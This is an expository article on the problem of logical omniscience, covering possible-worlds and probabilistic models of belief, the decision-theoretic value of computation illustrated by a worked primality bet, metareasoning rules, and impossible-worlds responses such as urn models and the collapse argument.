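# Representing uncertainty about logical facts in agents that plan before computing

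## The problem of logical omniscience

An agent (a person, firm, program or anything else that holds beliefs and picks actions) is logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including every logical truth. No person or machine is logically omniscient, but in the standard mathematical models of knowledge, belief and probability, every agent is. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have discussed this mismatch since the 1960s. It is harmless for many purposes, but it is a serious problem when the question is how an agent should decide whether to do a calculation, because an agent that already believes all the answers has no reason to calculate.

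Logical facts are claims whose truth depends on logic or mathematics alone. Whether 8,633 is prime is a question of logical fact, and so is whether the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. Whether it is raining in Oslo is an empirical question, because the weather could have been different and one finds out by looking. The answer about 8,633 could not have been different, and one finds it by working it out or by asking someone who has. People are uncertain about both kinds of question and often act without noticing which kind they face. The standard models can represent uncertainty about empirical questions but not about logical ones.

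### Belief as truth in every world left open

The usual model of belief goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. It uses possible worlds, which are complete and logically consistent ways things might be. A world is complete if, for every sentence the model can express, either the sentence or its negation is true in that world, and consistent if the two are never both true. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and the agent believes a sentence when the sentence is true in all the remaining worlds.

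The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives this example. Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. The hen in it always clucks, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. The sentences "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard" can each be true or false, which gives four possible worlds. The clucking rules out the two without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe believes that there is one. Only one of them contains a dog, so she has no belief about whether there is a dog.

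Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes the model using a set W of possible worlds, a subset W′ containing the worlds the agent considers possible, and an assignment of true or false to each basic sentence at each world. The agent believes a sentence A if and only if A is true at every world in W′. If the actual world is guaranteed to be in W′, everything the agent believes is true, and theorists call this knowledge. Otherwise they call it belief, though the distinction doesn't affect what follows.

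Suppose now that B is a logical consequence of A.

1. The agent believes A, so A is true at every world in W′.
2. B follows from A, so no possible world makes A true and B false.
3. Therefore B is true at every world in W′, and the agent believes B.

Logicians say that the agent's beliefs are closed under logical consequence, which means that the agent already believes everything that follows logically from them. The same argument works for several premises taken together. Its three lines include no terms for time, effort or memory. The agent also believes every logical truth without needing a premise, because logical truths hold at every possible world and therefore at every world in W′. The elementary rules of arithmetic imply that 8,633 equals 89 × 97, so the number is not prime in any possible world, and every agent in the model who has those rules believes that it is not prime.

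Changing which worlds the agent considers possible does not avoid closure, the principle that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, closure holds in every possible-worlds model, however those worlds are chosen. By contrast, logicians can keep or drop the disputed principle that someone who knows a thing must also know that they know it, by changing which worlds the agent can reach from each world.

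A modeller can avoid the problem by entering "8,633 is prime" as a basic sentence, but only if the language contains nothing else about the number. The formal language treats basic sentences as units without inner structure, so this one, like the sentence about the hen, can be true in some worlds and false in others. If the modeller adds the sentence "8,633 = 89 × 97", which is easy to check, some of those worlds will contain a prime that is the product of two smaller numbers. Those worlds are not possible worlds in the sense defined above.

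### The same result for probability

Degrees of belief have the same problem, even though they were invented to represent uncertainty. Suppose each world has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the agent's credence in a sentence (its degree of belief, between 0 and 1) is the total weight of the worlds where the sentence is true. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so they get equal credence. A mathematical truth is true in all worlds and gets 1, while a mathematical falsehood gets 0. Zoe can therefore give the claim about the dog a credence of 0.3, but her credence in "8,633 is prime" has to be 0 or 1.

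The worlds are not to blame, because the same thing follows from the probability axioms when one states them directly for sentences. By those axioms no credence is negative, a logical truth gets 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their credences. Let A and B be equivalent. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, and "A or not-B" is a logical truth, which gives

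Cr(A) + Cr(not-B) = 1.

Cr(B) + Cr(not-B) also equals 1, so Cr(A) = Cr(B). This holds even if the proof that A and B are equivalent is four hundred pages long.

A logically omniscient agent also can't change its credences by computing mathematical truths. Under the usual rule, an agent that learns E changes its credence in A to Cr(A and E)/Cr(E). If E is a mathematical truth, then Cr(E) = 1 and Cr(A and E) = Cr(A), so the agent's credence in A stays the same.

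### Savage's digit of π

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory of subjective probability and expected utility its best-known form in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. He raised the difficulty himself in a 1967 paper, "Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability", where he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether any attempt would lead to paradox. He leaned towards paradox but could not prove it. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying the same year, thought that weaker axioms would be enough to allow for it.

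Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $20 if the digit in some distant decimal place of π is a 7. Most people would reason that there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them, so they would assign a credence of 1/10, value the ticket at $2, and buy it. They would not spend an evening computing the digit for a few dollars. This seems sensible, but under the probability axioms it is a mistake whatever the digit is, because the only permissible credences are 0 and 1.

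Savage worried that the theory requires too much computing, but an agent that already satisfies the theory never has a reason to compute at all. The value of a computation is the expected gain from acting after it instead of acting now, before subtracting the time and money it uses. Suppose Zoe is such an agent and wants to feed the hen only if there is no dog about. The worlds she considers possible differ over the dog, and in one of them she would act differently after looking out of the window, so looking has value. A calculation could have value in the same way only if its result differed between the worlds she considers possible, but it has the same result in every possible world. She therefore already has credence 1 in the actual result and already prefers whatever action it supports, so calculating would not change what she does. Every computation has zero value for her, and any time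 or money spent on it is a loss.

A model that assumes logical omniscience implies that an agent should never compute. This is good advice for an omniscient agent but very bad advice for any other, and the model provides no way to derive better advice.

The gap also matters outside philosophy. Halpern and Pucella mention distributed computing, where working out what a process needs to know to perform optimally may take too long for any practical algorithm. They also mention game theory, where the players may find an equilibrium too hard to compute, and security, where an analyst wants to describe an attacker who cannot factor a large number. A logically omniscient attacker can read every message whose key follows from public information, so a model that assumes omniscience is useless for the analyst's purpose.

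### Can one defend omniscience as an ideal?

Hintikka saw the problem from the start, conceding in the 1962 book that a person who knows p may not know q even when q follows from p, because the person "may fail to see that p entails q". Hintikka's first response was to change the vocabulary. Someone who knows a theory's axioms but denies one of its distant theorems is not irrational or dishonest, as the word "inconsistent" would suggest, so Hintikka preferred to call the denial "indefensible". On this reading, the model describes what is implicit in an agent's knowledge, whether or not the agent can extract it. Critics objected that the new word still implies blame, when the agent is only limited in its ability to reason. The reading also has a more practical problem, because an agent making a decision cannot act on a number's primality until it has worked it out, even if the primality is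 implicit in the arithmetic it knows.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* sets out the more general defence, which compares omniscience to a frictionless plane. Physicists begin with the simple case and add complications later. On this argument, we should likewise describe the ideal reasoner first and then judge real reasoners by how close they come to it. An adult who checks many beliefs for consistency comes closer than a child who checks few.

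The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out in 1986 that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table. The table would have 2¹⁴⁰ lines, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², one for each way of assigning true and false to the beliefs. (The encyclopedia article describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs have only 9,730 pairs.) Cleverer methods can avoid much of this work in favourable cases, but the calculation still makes full consistency an odd requirement for anybody.

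The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records two objections to the comparison with physics. The first is that it is unclear whether an ideal agent, to whom every conclusion is immediately available, reasons at all, or what it would mean to resemble one. The second is that physicists later add friction back to their models, whereas many philosophers treat the ideal as the final result. The second objection is the serious one for this topic. A theory of when to compute is about the time and effort reasoning takes and the ignorance it removes, and the idealization leaves out both, much as a frictionless model would leave out what makes brakes work.

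### Three sources of ignorance

Fagin and Halpern, in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stressed that agents fall short of omniscience for several reasons. Three are worth distinguishing because a planner can respond to each differently.

An agent may never have thought of the question. Someone who has never met the idea of a prime number has no opinion, not even a hesitant one, about whether 8,633 is prime. The standard model cannot represent this either, since it starts from a fixed list of basic sentences. If Zoe has no concept of a fox, her model has no sentence for a fox getting into her yard. An agent in this position cannot judge whether the question is worth answering, although it may have a general suspicion that it has overlooked something.

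An agent may also have a question and a method for answering it, but not yet have worked out the answer. To find out whether 8,633 is prime, it can try dividing by the 24 primes below 93. If it tries them in increasing order, it won't find a divisor until the last one, 89. Finding a remote digit of π is the same kind of problem on a larger scale. To get the answer, the agent needs time, memory or money, all of which it can choose to spend.

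An agent may also have no method that would settle a logical question. Suppose it wants to know whether a run of a thousand consecutive 7s occurs anywhere in π, and it can only compute one digit after another. If there is such a run, the agent will eventually reach it. If there is none, the search will never end, and the agent will never be able to conclude from it that the answer is no. A proof might settle that question, but better methods cannot remove this kind of ignorance altogether. No single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

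An agent can find it hard to tell a calculation that is unfinished from one that will never finish. After a week of searching for the run of 7s, it cannot tell whether another week would be enough or whether the search would never succeed. It still needs some belief about this to decide whether to continue.

### The primality bet

The simplest case for a theory of computing before acting is an agent that understands a question and has a method for answering it, but has not yet used the method. Suppose an agent can take either $60 or a box that pays $100 if a particular 500-digit number n is prime and nothing otherwise. The agent can see all 500 digits. The number was drawn at random from a long list, and the agent knows that half the entries are prime, but not which ones. Every entry ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the last digit does not reveal whether n is prime.

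The standard theory works well while the sheet is still face down. The agent does not know which entry it has drawn, and half the entries are prime, so its credence that the number on the sheet is prime is 1/2. Then it turns the sheet over and reads the digits. If the agent is logically omniscient, only worlds with this number on the sheet remain, and the number is prime in all of them or in none, so the credence jumps to 1 or 0 as soon as the agent has finished reading. A real agent has learned 500 digits and still does not know whether they form a prime. It has no reason to think this number more or less likely to be prime than the others on the list, so it can reasonably stay at 1/2, even though whether the number is prime was never a matter of chance.

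The agent can also test n before choosing. The number is too large to divide by every smaller prime, but there are much faster tests that do not look for factors. A computer can run one in a moment, while a person with pencil and paper would need years, so the effort required depends on the agent. Without a test, the box is worth $50 at even odds, and the agent should take the $60. Whether the agent should test n depends on how likely it thinks the test is to show that n is prime, but the standard theory allows that credence to be only 0 or 1.

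## The value of a computation not yet run

Logic can show that an inference is valid, but not whether it is worth making. According to Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, the only advice available to a purely logical reasoner is "If it's sound, do it!" A reasoner that followed this advice would spend much of its time drawing valid conclusions it had no use for. Doyle instead treats inference as something an agent chooses to do, with advantages and disadvantages like any other choice. The agent in the primality bet makes such a choice when it decides whether to pay for a test of n.

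### The formula

An agent that acts now gets the expected payoff of the act that looks best now. If it computes first, it will choose after seeing the result, and different results may lead it to different acts. It does not yet know which result it will see, so it averages over the possible ones, weighting each by its credence in it. The difference between the two figures is the value of the computation, and subtracting the cost gives the net value:

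net value = Σᵣ Cr(r) × maxₐ EU(a | r) − maxₐ EU(a) − cost

Here r ranges over the possible results and a over the available acts. EU(a) is the expected payoff of a under the agent's current credences, and EU(a | r) is its expected payoff once the agent has learned r. Many authors use "value of computation" for the net figure. The sums below are in dollars and assume that the agent values every dollar equally.

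Suppose a full test of n costs $16 and always gives the right answer. Without testing, the agent would take the $60, because the box is worth only $50 on average. If it tests first, it will take the box and get $100 if n turns out to be prime, and take the $60 if n is composite. Its credence in each result is 1/2, so choosing after the test is worth $80 on average. The value of the test is therefore $20, and its net value is $4 after subtracting the cost.

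All of that $20 comes from the chance that the test will change the agent's choice. Without the test, the agent would take the $60. Half the time, the test will lead it to choose the box instead and gain $40 more.

### Good's theorem

Ignoring the time and resources it uses, a computation never has negative value for an agent that meets certain conditions. The British mathematician I. J. Good proved this for evidence in general in a three-page note in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is just as correct. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds several forerunners, among them an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's 1954 book.

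The proof is short. Let a₀ be an act that looks best now. Whatever result r arrives, the agent can still choose a₀, so the best act after r is at least as good as a₀ is after r:

maxₐ EU(a | r) ≥ EU(a₀ | r)

Multiplying both sides by Cr(r) and summing over all the results makes the left side the expected payoff of choosing after the result. The right side becomes EU(a₀), the expected payoff of choosing now, because the present credences of an agent that updates by conditioning are the weighted average of the credences it would have after each result. Choosing later is therefore at least as good as choosing now, and the two are equally good only if the same act would be best whatever the result.

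Good's theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the agent will update by conditioning and then choose the best act by its new credences. The second is that running the computation takes no time or other resources and doesn't change the payoffs of the acts. This may be false if, for example, a rival can see the agent computing and reacts to it. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) finds that the value of extra computation can be negative for agents built on language models. The theorem still holds when its assumptions do, so these agents must violate at least one of them. For example, an agent might get a misleading result and be unable to ignore it.

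The proof does not require the results to be empirical. It requires the agent's credences over the possible results to obey the probability axioms. In the primality bet, those credences need to cover only a few cases, not all of arithmetic.

### The bet with two tests

Suppose the agent can also buy a quick check for $2. The check tries only small divisors, so it clears every prime, and it exposes half of the composites on the list. The agent now has three cases to consider:

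- n is prime and the check clears it (credence 1/2)
- n is composite and the check clears it anyway (credence 1/4)
- n is composite and the check exposes it (credence 1/4)

Only one of these is logically possible for the number on the sheet, but the agent cannot tell which.

If the agent buys only the quick check, its credence that n will pass is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If n passes, the agent's credence that n is prime rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so the box is worth $66.67 and the agent takes it. If n fails, it is composite, and the agent takes the $60. The expected payoff is 3/4 × $66.67 + 1/4 × $60 = $65, or $63 after paying for the check.

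The agent can also run the quick check first and buy the full test only if n passes. Once n has passed, taking the box without the full test is worth $66.67. Buying the full test is worth 2/3 × $100 + 1/3 × $60 − $16 = $70.67, so the agent should buy it. Before the quick check, the whole plan is worth 3/4 × $70.67 + 1/4 × $60 − $2 = $66.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
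| Take the $60 without computing | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Quick check only | $65 | $2 | $63 |
| Full test at once | $80 | $16 | $64 |
| Quick check, then full test if n is cleared | $80 | $14 | $66 |

The last two plans always lead to the same final choice, so they have the same expected payoff and differ only in cost. The quick check costs $2 and makes the full test unnecessary a quarter of the time, which saves $4 on average. The other three quarters of the time, the agent spends $18, which is $2 more than if it had gone straight to the full test.

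### Russell and Wefald's rule

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this kind of calculation into a method for controlling a program's reasoning. They called it metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do, and its best-known statement is in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) describes a procedure in which the program keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive expected net value, and then takes the action that looks best.

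When a computation could revise the value of an action other than the current favourite, Russell's formula for its benefit is the average amount by which the revised value would exceed the favourite's, counting zero when it falls short. In the primality bet, the favourite is taking the $60. The quick check would raise the box's value to $66.67 three times out of four, an average excess of $5. The full test would raise it to $100 half the time, an average excess of $20.

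Russell and Wefald needed some simplifying assumptions to make the method practical. One is that the program can measure the loss from delay separately from the quality of the action, then subtract the loss. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) notes that this holds only under certain conditions. It would fail, for example, if the box's prize shrank while the agent was computing. Another assumption is that each computation changes the estimated value of only one action. The most important is the single-step assumption, under which the program values each computation as if it were the last.

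In the primality bet, the single-step assumption leads to the wrong plan. The quick check has a net value of $3 and the full test has a net value of $4, so the rule picks the full test. The agent ends up with $64 on average when it could have had $66. The rule counts how much the quick check improves the immediate choice, but leaves out the $4 it would save on later testing.

The error is worse if the certain payment is $70 instead of $60. The quick check alone is then useless, because the box is worth only $66.67 even if the number passes. Buying the check would leave the agent with $68. Running the full test immediately gives 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $70 − $16 = $69, which is also less than $70. Neither computation is worth its cost on its own, so an agent following the single-step rule takes the $70. But running the quick check, and then the full test if the number passes, has an expected payoff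 of $85 and an expected cost of $14, which leaves $71. Dividing each computation's value by its cost, a common shortcut, doesn't help, since the ratio is zero for the quick check and below one for the full test.

In the abstract of *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption "untenable in general", and report in the same sentence that a program using it did well at the board game Othello. Russell reports that a later version played against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, with both programs using the same function to evaluate positions. Against a search six moves deep, it won six games and lost two, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger, but a sixtyfold reduction in positions examined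 is unlikely to be luck. The single-step rule can therefore direct a search far more efficiently than a method that ignores the value of computation, even though its assumption is wrong in general.

### Looking further ahead

The obvious repair is to value whole plans. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes the problem as a series of choices. The agent's situation is the list of results it has obtained so far, and at each point it can run another computation or stop and act. If there are finitely many situations, the agent can work backwards from the last ones, finding the best choice in each and using its value to judge the choices before it. The calculation above reached $66 this way, by first settling what to do after n had passed.

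Hay and colleagues also prove when the single-step rule can be trusted. If it recommends a computation, the best policy also computes, though perhaps something different. This happened with the $60 payment. The rule may stop too early, as it did with $70, but stopping is right if the rule would stop now and would also stop after every possible series of further results. The $70 case fails that condition because the rule would call for the full test once n had passed the quick check.

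Their work also limits how much computing can be worthwhile. On average, the best policy spends no more on computing than the value of learning everything relevant for free, which is $20 in the primality bet, but no such limit applies to a single run. Suppose an agent is comparing an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and it can simulate the second option. If each simulation costs little enough, the agent should continue as long as the numbers of simulated successes and failures differ by at most one. The numbers could stay that close for any length of time, though the agent will eventually stop with probability 1.

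Hay and colleagues show that an agent cannot, in general, find the best computation by scoring each one independently of the alternatives and picking the highest score. In their example, action A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, action B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and action C has a known value. Finding out the value of A or B reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2 each time. If C is worth 0, investigating A first gives an expected payoff of 1.05, and investigating B first gives about 1.01. If C is worth 1, investigating B first is better, at about 1.20 compared with 1.14 for A, even though A and B are unchanged.

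Such scores do exist for a related problem, the economist Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem of 1979, in which a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best prize found. A box's score, which *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) calls its fair cap, is the amount τ at which the average excess of the prize over τ equals the cost of opening the box. If the full test in the primality bet is treated as a box, 1/2 × ($100 − τ) = $16, so τ = $68. This agrees with the results above, where the full test alone was worth buying with $60 in hand but not with $70.

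But Weitzman's searcher has to open a box before taking its prize, and the agent in the primality bet doesn't. If the certain payment were $20, the score would still favour the test, even though testing would leave the agent with $44 on average and taking the box unopened would be worth $50. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that when a searcher may take a box unopened, simple rankings are no longer optimal, and the best order for inspecting two boxes can depend on what a third turns out to contain. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a variant closer to the choice between the quick check and the full test, in which the searcher can open a box partly or fully. In this variant, the best policy that fixes in advance which boxes to open only partly at first achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

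As a compromise, Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which looks any number of computations ahead but considers only those about a single action. In simulated problems with 25 options, it did better than every other method they tried. The single-step rule did badly because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change the choice. In the primality bet, both tests are about the box, so a blinkered agent would find the $66 plan.

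Recent work has mostly generalized the theory or found cases where it becomes simple. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a result by Hammar and colleagues that, for programs that repeatedly revise their own answers, the threshold for stopping does not depend on how many rounds remain. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives equations that describe the best policy for several kinds of search, and separates the value of a computation from the amount of information it provides. The two coincide when the agent's task is to report credences scored by a logarithmic rule, but when the task is to choose an action, ranking computations by information can be wrong by an arbitrarily large factor.

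The two unknowns in Tuisov's proof could be, for example, how a fair coin landed and whether a machine has a fault, which happens one time in ten. Suppose a wrong guess about the coin costs one cent and a wrong guess about the fault costs a dollar. Learning how the coin landed provides more than twice as much information (1 bit against 0.47), but it saves only half a cent on average, while learning whether the machine has a fault saves ten cents.

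### Five requirements

The $66 plan was easy to find because the example included all the numbers. An agent that must supply them itself needs a way to represent logical uncertainty that meets five requirements.

1. It must allow intermediate credences for unsettled logical facts. Without them every test has zero value, as it does for a logically omniscient agent. The exact credence matters too. At 0.9 the untested box is worth $90 and the full test would raise this only to $96, so the agent should not pay $16 for it.

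2. It must provide credences for the results of computations not yet run, and link those results to payoffs. Tuisov lists a predictive model of this kind among the things the method cannot do without. The need for a link comes out in an argument by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* Suppose an agent can go left, go right, or first calculate which is better and then go that way. If it regards the outcome of the calculation as independent of everything that affects the payoffs, then calculating is, by its own lights, just a lottery between left and right with a fee attached, and can never beat the better of the two. In the same way, an agent that expected the full test to print "prime" half the time, but saw no connection between the printout and the box, would still value the box at $50 after either result. It also has to connect the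 computations with one another, or it could not see that the quick check sometimes makes the full test unnecessary.

3. It must include a rule for how beliefs change when a computation ends, and take account of the cost. The agent can judge whether to continue after the quick check only because it knows that its credence will then be 2/3. Conditioning gives that figure, but what the agent learns is that n has no small divisors, which is a logical truth if it is true at all. In the standard theory learning a logical truth changes nothing, so the agent needs some other justification for the step. The cost can also depend on the results, since the best plan costs either $2 or $18.

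4. It must not let the agent miss obvious consequences. If the quick check finds that 7 divides n, the agent should immediately treat the box as worthless, without paying for another computation to find that out. This rules out an easy way of meeting the first requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Good suggested in 1983 that one could replace uncertainty about a mathematical truth with uncertainty about what an accomplice knows, where the accomplice knows the truth but describes it incompletely. For the primality bet, this amounts to turning the sheet face down again. The agent gets its credence of 1/2 back, but it can no longer use the digits. If their sum is a multiple of 3, then so is n, and an agent that has noticed this should not still be at 1/2.

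5. It must be cheaper to use than the computation it is judging. Tuisov points out that finding the best policy exactly is generally as hard as the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show that planning which actions to evaluate is computationally hard even if the agent can take only one step in evaluating each. With ten different tests there are already more than 3.6 million orders in which to run them all. The primality bet has only two, and the best plan gains $6 over taking the $60 at once and $2 over going straight to the full test. If working out the plan costs more than $2, the agent would do better to buy the full test straight away, and if it has already spent more than $6 on planning, it would have done better to take the $60 without thinking about it.

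## Impossible worlds as a model of belief

In the standard model, an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs because every world it can leave open obeys the laws of logic. One of the oldest fixes is to let the agent also leave open some impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might be that break a law of logic or mathematics, though the agent may not notice. In the primality bet, the agent could leave open a world in which n is prime and another in which n is composite. One of them is impossible, but the agent can't tell which, so it has no belief about whether n is prime.

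### Hintikka's proposal

Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, blamed omniscience on one of four assumptions, which Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out roughly as follows:

- A person knows a sentence if and only if it is true in every world that the person's knowledge leaves open.
- Some people know a sentence without knowing everything that follows from it.
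- A sentence is a logical truth if and only if it is true in every logically possible world.
- Every world that a person's knowledge leaves open is logically possible.

These claims cannot all be true. Hintikka thought it obvious that people miss some consequences of what they believe, and he rejected the assumption that every world they leave open is logically possible. He argued that someone who cannot follow every consequence has to keep in view "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

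The usual formal version, which Halpern and Pucella credit to a 1982 paper by the logician Veikko Rantala, makes one change to the standard model. It lets W′, the set of worlds that the agent considers possible, include worlds outside W, the set of possible worlds. At a possible world the usual rules apply. "Not A" is true when A is not, "A and B" is true when both parts are, and "the agent believes A" is true when A is true at every world in W′, possible or impossible. At an impossible world, the modeller simply lists which sentences are true, and the list can include "A and B" but not A, or both A and not-A. Logical truth still means truth at every possible world, so the change affects only the agent's beliefs and leaves the logic the same.

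The argument for omniscience now fails at its last step. Even if B follows from A, W′ may contain an impossible world that lists A but not B, so the agent can believe A without believing B. Suppose an agent leaves open two worlds that both contain the elementary rules of arithmetic. One also contains "8,633 is composite" and the other "8,633 is prime". The agent believes the rules but has no belief about whether 8,633 is prime. When it discovers that 89 × 97 = 8,633, it can discard the impossible world and come to believe that 8,633 is composite.

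### Urn models

An arbitrary list may contain an obvious contradiction, whereas Hintikka wanted worlds whose contradictions are too subtle for the agent to notice. He found them in Rantala's "urn models", also published in 1975. These models are based on a game in which two players draw individuals from an urn. One player draws for each "every" in a sentence and tries to make the sentence false, while the other draws for each "some" and tries to make it true. The sentence is true if the player who draws for "some" can always win. In an ordinary world the urn has the same contents at every draw, but in an urn model individuals can disappear between draws and come back later.

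This example is adapted from Jago, with a small correction. Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself. "Someone knows everyone" is true because of Ann. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false, because Bob knows only himself and he doesn't know Ann. Now suppose Ann vanishes from the urn after the second draw. The last "everyone" then covers only Bob, whom they both know, so the sentence becomes true. (In Jago's version, Ann is the one who stays for the third draw, but then the sentence is still false.) An agent that can follow only two draws cannot tell this world from an ordinary one, but an agent that can follow three will notice that Ann is missing.

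This gives a precise meaning to "subtly impossible", but it has two serious limits. Urns affect only "every" and "some", so the agent still believes everything that follows from its beliefs by "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. It would immediately spot any inconsistency of this kind among Cherniak's 140 beliefs. Jago also doubts that the number of draws measures reasoning ability. On this model, a mathematician who proves a theorem that takes ten draws to understand must also know every unrelated nine-draw sentence that follows from what she knows. The measure is no use for the primality bet, because "No two numbers greater than 1 multiply to give n" takes two draws whether n has four digits or 500.

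### No logic, or a weaker logic

Most later versions drop the urns and choose between two kinds of impossible world. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, use the philosopher Francesco Berto's names for the two options. On the "American" view, any set of sentences, however absurd, can make up an impossible world. On the "Australasian" view, impossible worlds must obey some logic weaker than classical logic.

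If impossible worlds are unrestricted, the agent need not draw any inference at all. Bjerring and Skipper imagine someone who sees heavy snow, believes that one should wear a winter jacket in heavy snow, and puts on a jacket. A theory can explain this only if it implies that the person makes a simple inference, and the American version does not imply this. An agent in the primality bet could likewise find that 7 divides n and still have no opinion about whether n is composite.

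Jago (who calls worlds of this kind "open worlds") adds that they make most of the model redundant. A single impossible world, whose list contains only the sentences true in every world the agent leaves open, can replace all of those worlds without changing the agent's beliefs. One could even drop that world and keep only the list, but then the model would no longer treat learning as ruling out possibilities. Jago suggests that many worlds may still be useful for describing what an agent regards as possible, and a planner needs them for this reason. If n is prime in one world and composite in another, the merged world contains neither answer, so the planner loses the alternatives it has to weigh.

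Requiring worlds to obey a weaker logic keeps some structure in an agent's beliefs. The logic is usually paraconsistent, so a sentence can be true, false, both or neither, and a contradiction does not imply everything. An agent can then believe p and "not p, or q" without believing q, because it may leave open a world where p is both true and false and q is not true. But the agent still has to believe "q, or else both p and not p". Jago points out that most people who believed this would reject the contradiction and conclude q, so it is odd to model them as believing the disjunction but not q.

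The larger problem is that the agent is still omniscient in the weaker logic. Two negations cancel in such a logic, so an agent that believes a sentence also believes it with any even number of negations in front, even if there are more negations than electrons in the universe. Weakening the logic also misdescribes the agent's limitation. Bjerring and Skipper mention a computer program that proves theorems in classical logic. The program is limited by time and memory, so treating it as a perfect reasoner in some other logic misdescribes both how it reasons and what limits it.

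### The collapse argument

Bjerring and Skipper show that we cannot require each world to contain the easy consequences of what it contains without also requiring it to contain the hard ones. They measure reasoning in steps, each of which applies one rule, such as modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". A consequence is easy if the agent can reach it within some small number of steps.

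Suppose that number is one, and that a world contains these five sentences about the primality bet:

1. The digits of n add up to 2,253.
2. If the digits add up to 2,253, they add up to a multiple of 3.
3. If the digits add up to a multiple of 3, n is a multiple of 3.
4. If n is a multiple of 3, n is composite.
5. If n is composite, the box is worthless.

Sentences 1 and 2 give "the digits add up to a multiple of 3" in one step, so the world must contain it. "n is a multiple of 3" is then only one step away, so the world must contain that too, and by the same reasoning it must contain "n is composite" and "the box is worthless". The requirement also applies to the sentences it adds, so the length of the chain doesn't matter. A test of a 500-digit number is a very long series of easy steps, so a world that contains the digits of n and the rules of arithmetic would also contain the result.

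If the rules together are strong enough for classical logic, a world that contains every easy consequence contains every consequence. The same argument applies directly to any set of beliefs, without worlds. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point about credences. If an agent's credence never falls from one line of a proof to the next, it cannot be lower at the end than at the beginning.

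*Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (Bjerring, 2013) proves a related result under a weaker condition on worlds. A world may leave out easy consequences, but it must not contain a contradiction that the agent could find in one step. No impossible world meets this condition if worlds must also be complete, meaning that each contains every sentence or its negation.

The five sentences show why. Suppose a complete world contains them and also "the box is not worthless", which makes it inconsistent. Because the world is complete, it contains either each claim in the chain or that claim's negation. It contains the claim about the digit sum and the negation of the claim that the box is worthless, so at some point in the chain it contains one claim and the negation of the next. It also contains the "if" sentence that connects them, so one use of modus ponens produces a contradiction. Bjerring's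 proof extends this to every complete but inconsistent world. If no small group of sentences in such a world clashed in this way, some assignment of true and false to its basic sentences would make every sentence in it true, and the world would be consistent.

The result depends on the worlds being complete. An incomplete world could contain the five sentences and the claim that the box is not worthless, but leave the claims in between undecided. Reaching a contradiction would then take four steps. Bjerring accepts that incomplete worlds may offer a way out, but asks how incomplete they can be. A competent agent would hardly take seriously a world that contained "A and B" but left A undecided. The collapse argument also applies to incomplete worlds, because any agent that is not omniscient must miss at least one easy consequence, and leaving the next claim undecided is a way of missing one.

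### Could it be indeterminate which consequence is missing?

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, accepts that real agents miss easy consequences of what they know, and calls these cases epistemic oversights. He argues that there is never a definite fact about which consequence an agent has missed. He compares this to the vagueness of words like "greedy". A party guest who takes three sweets is not greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can say exactly how many sweets make a guest greedy. Similarly, an agent's knowledge ends somewhere between the premises of a long proof and its conclusion, but nobody can identify exactly where.

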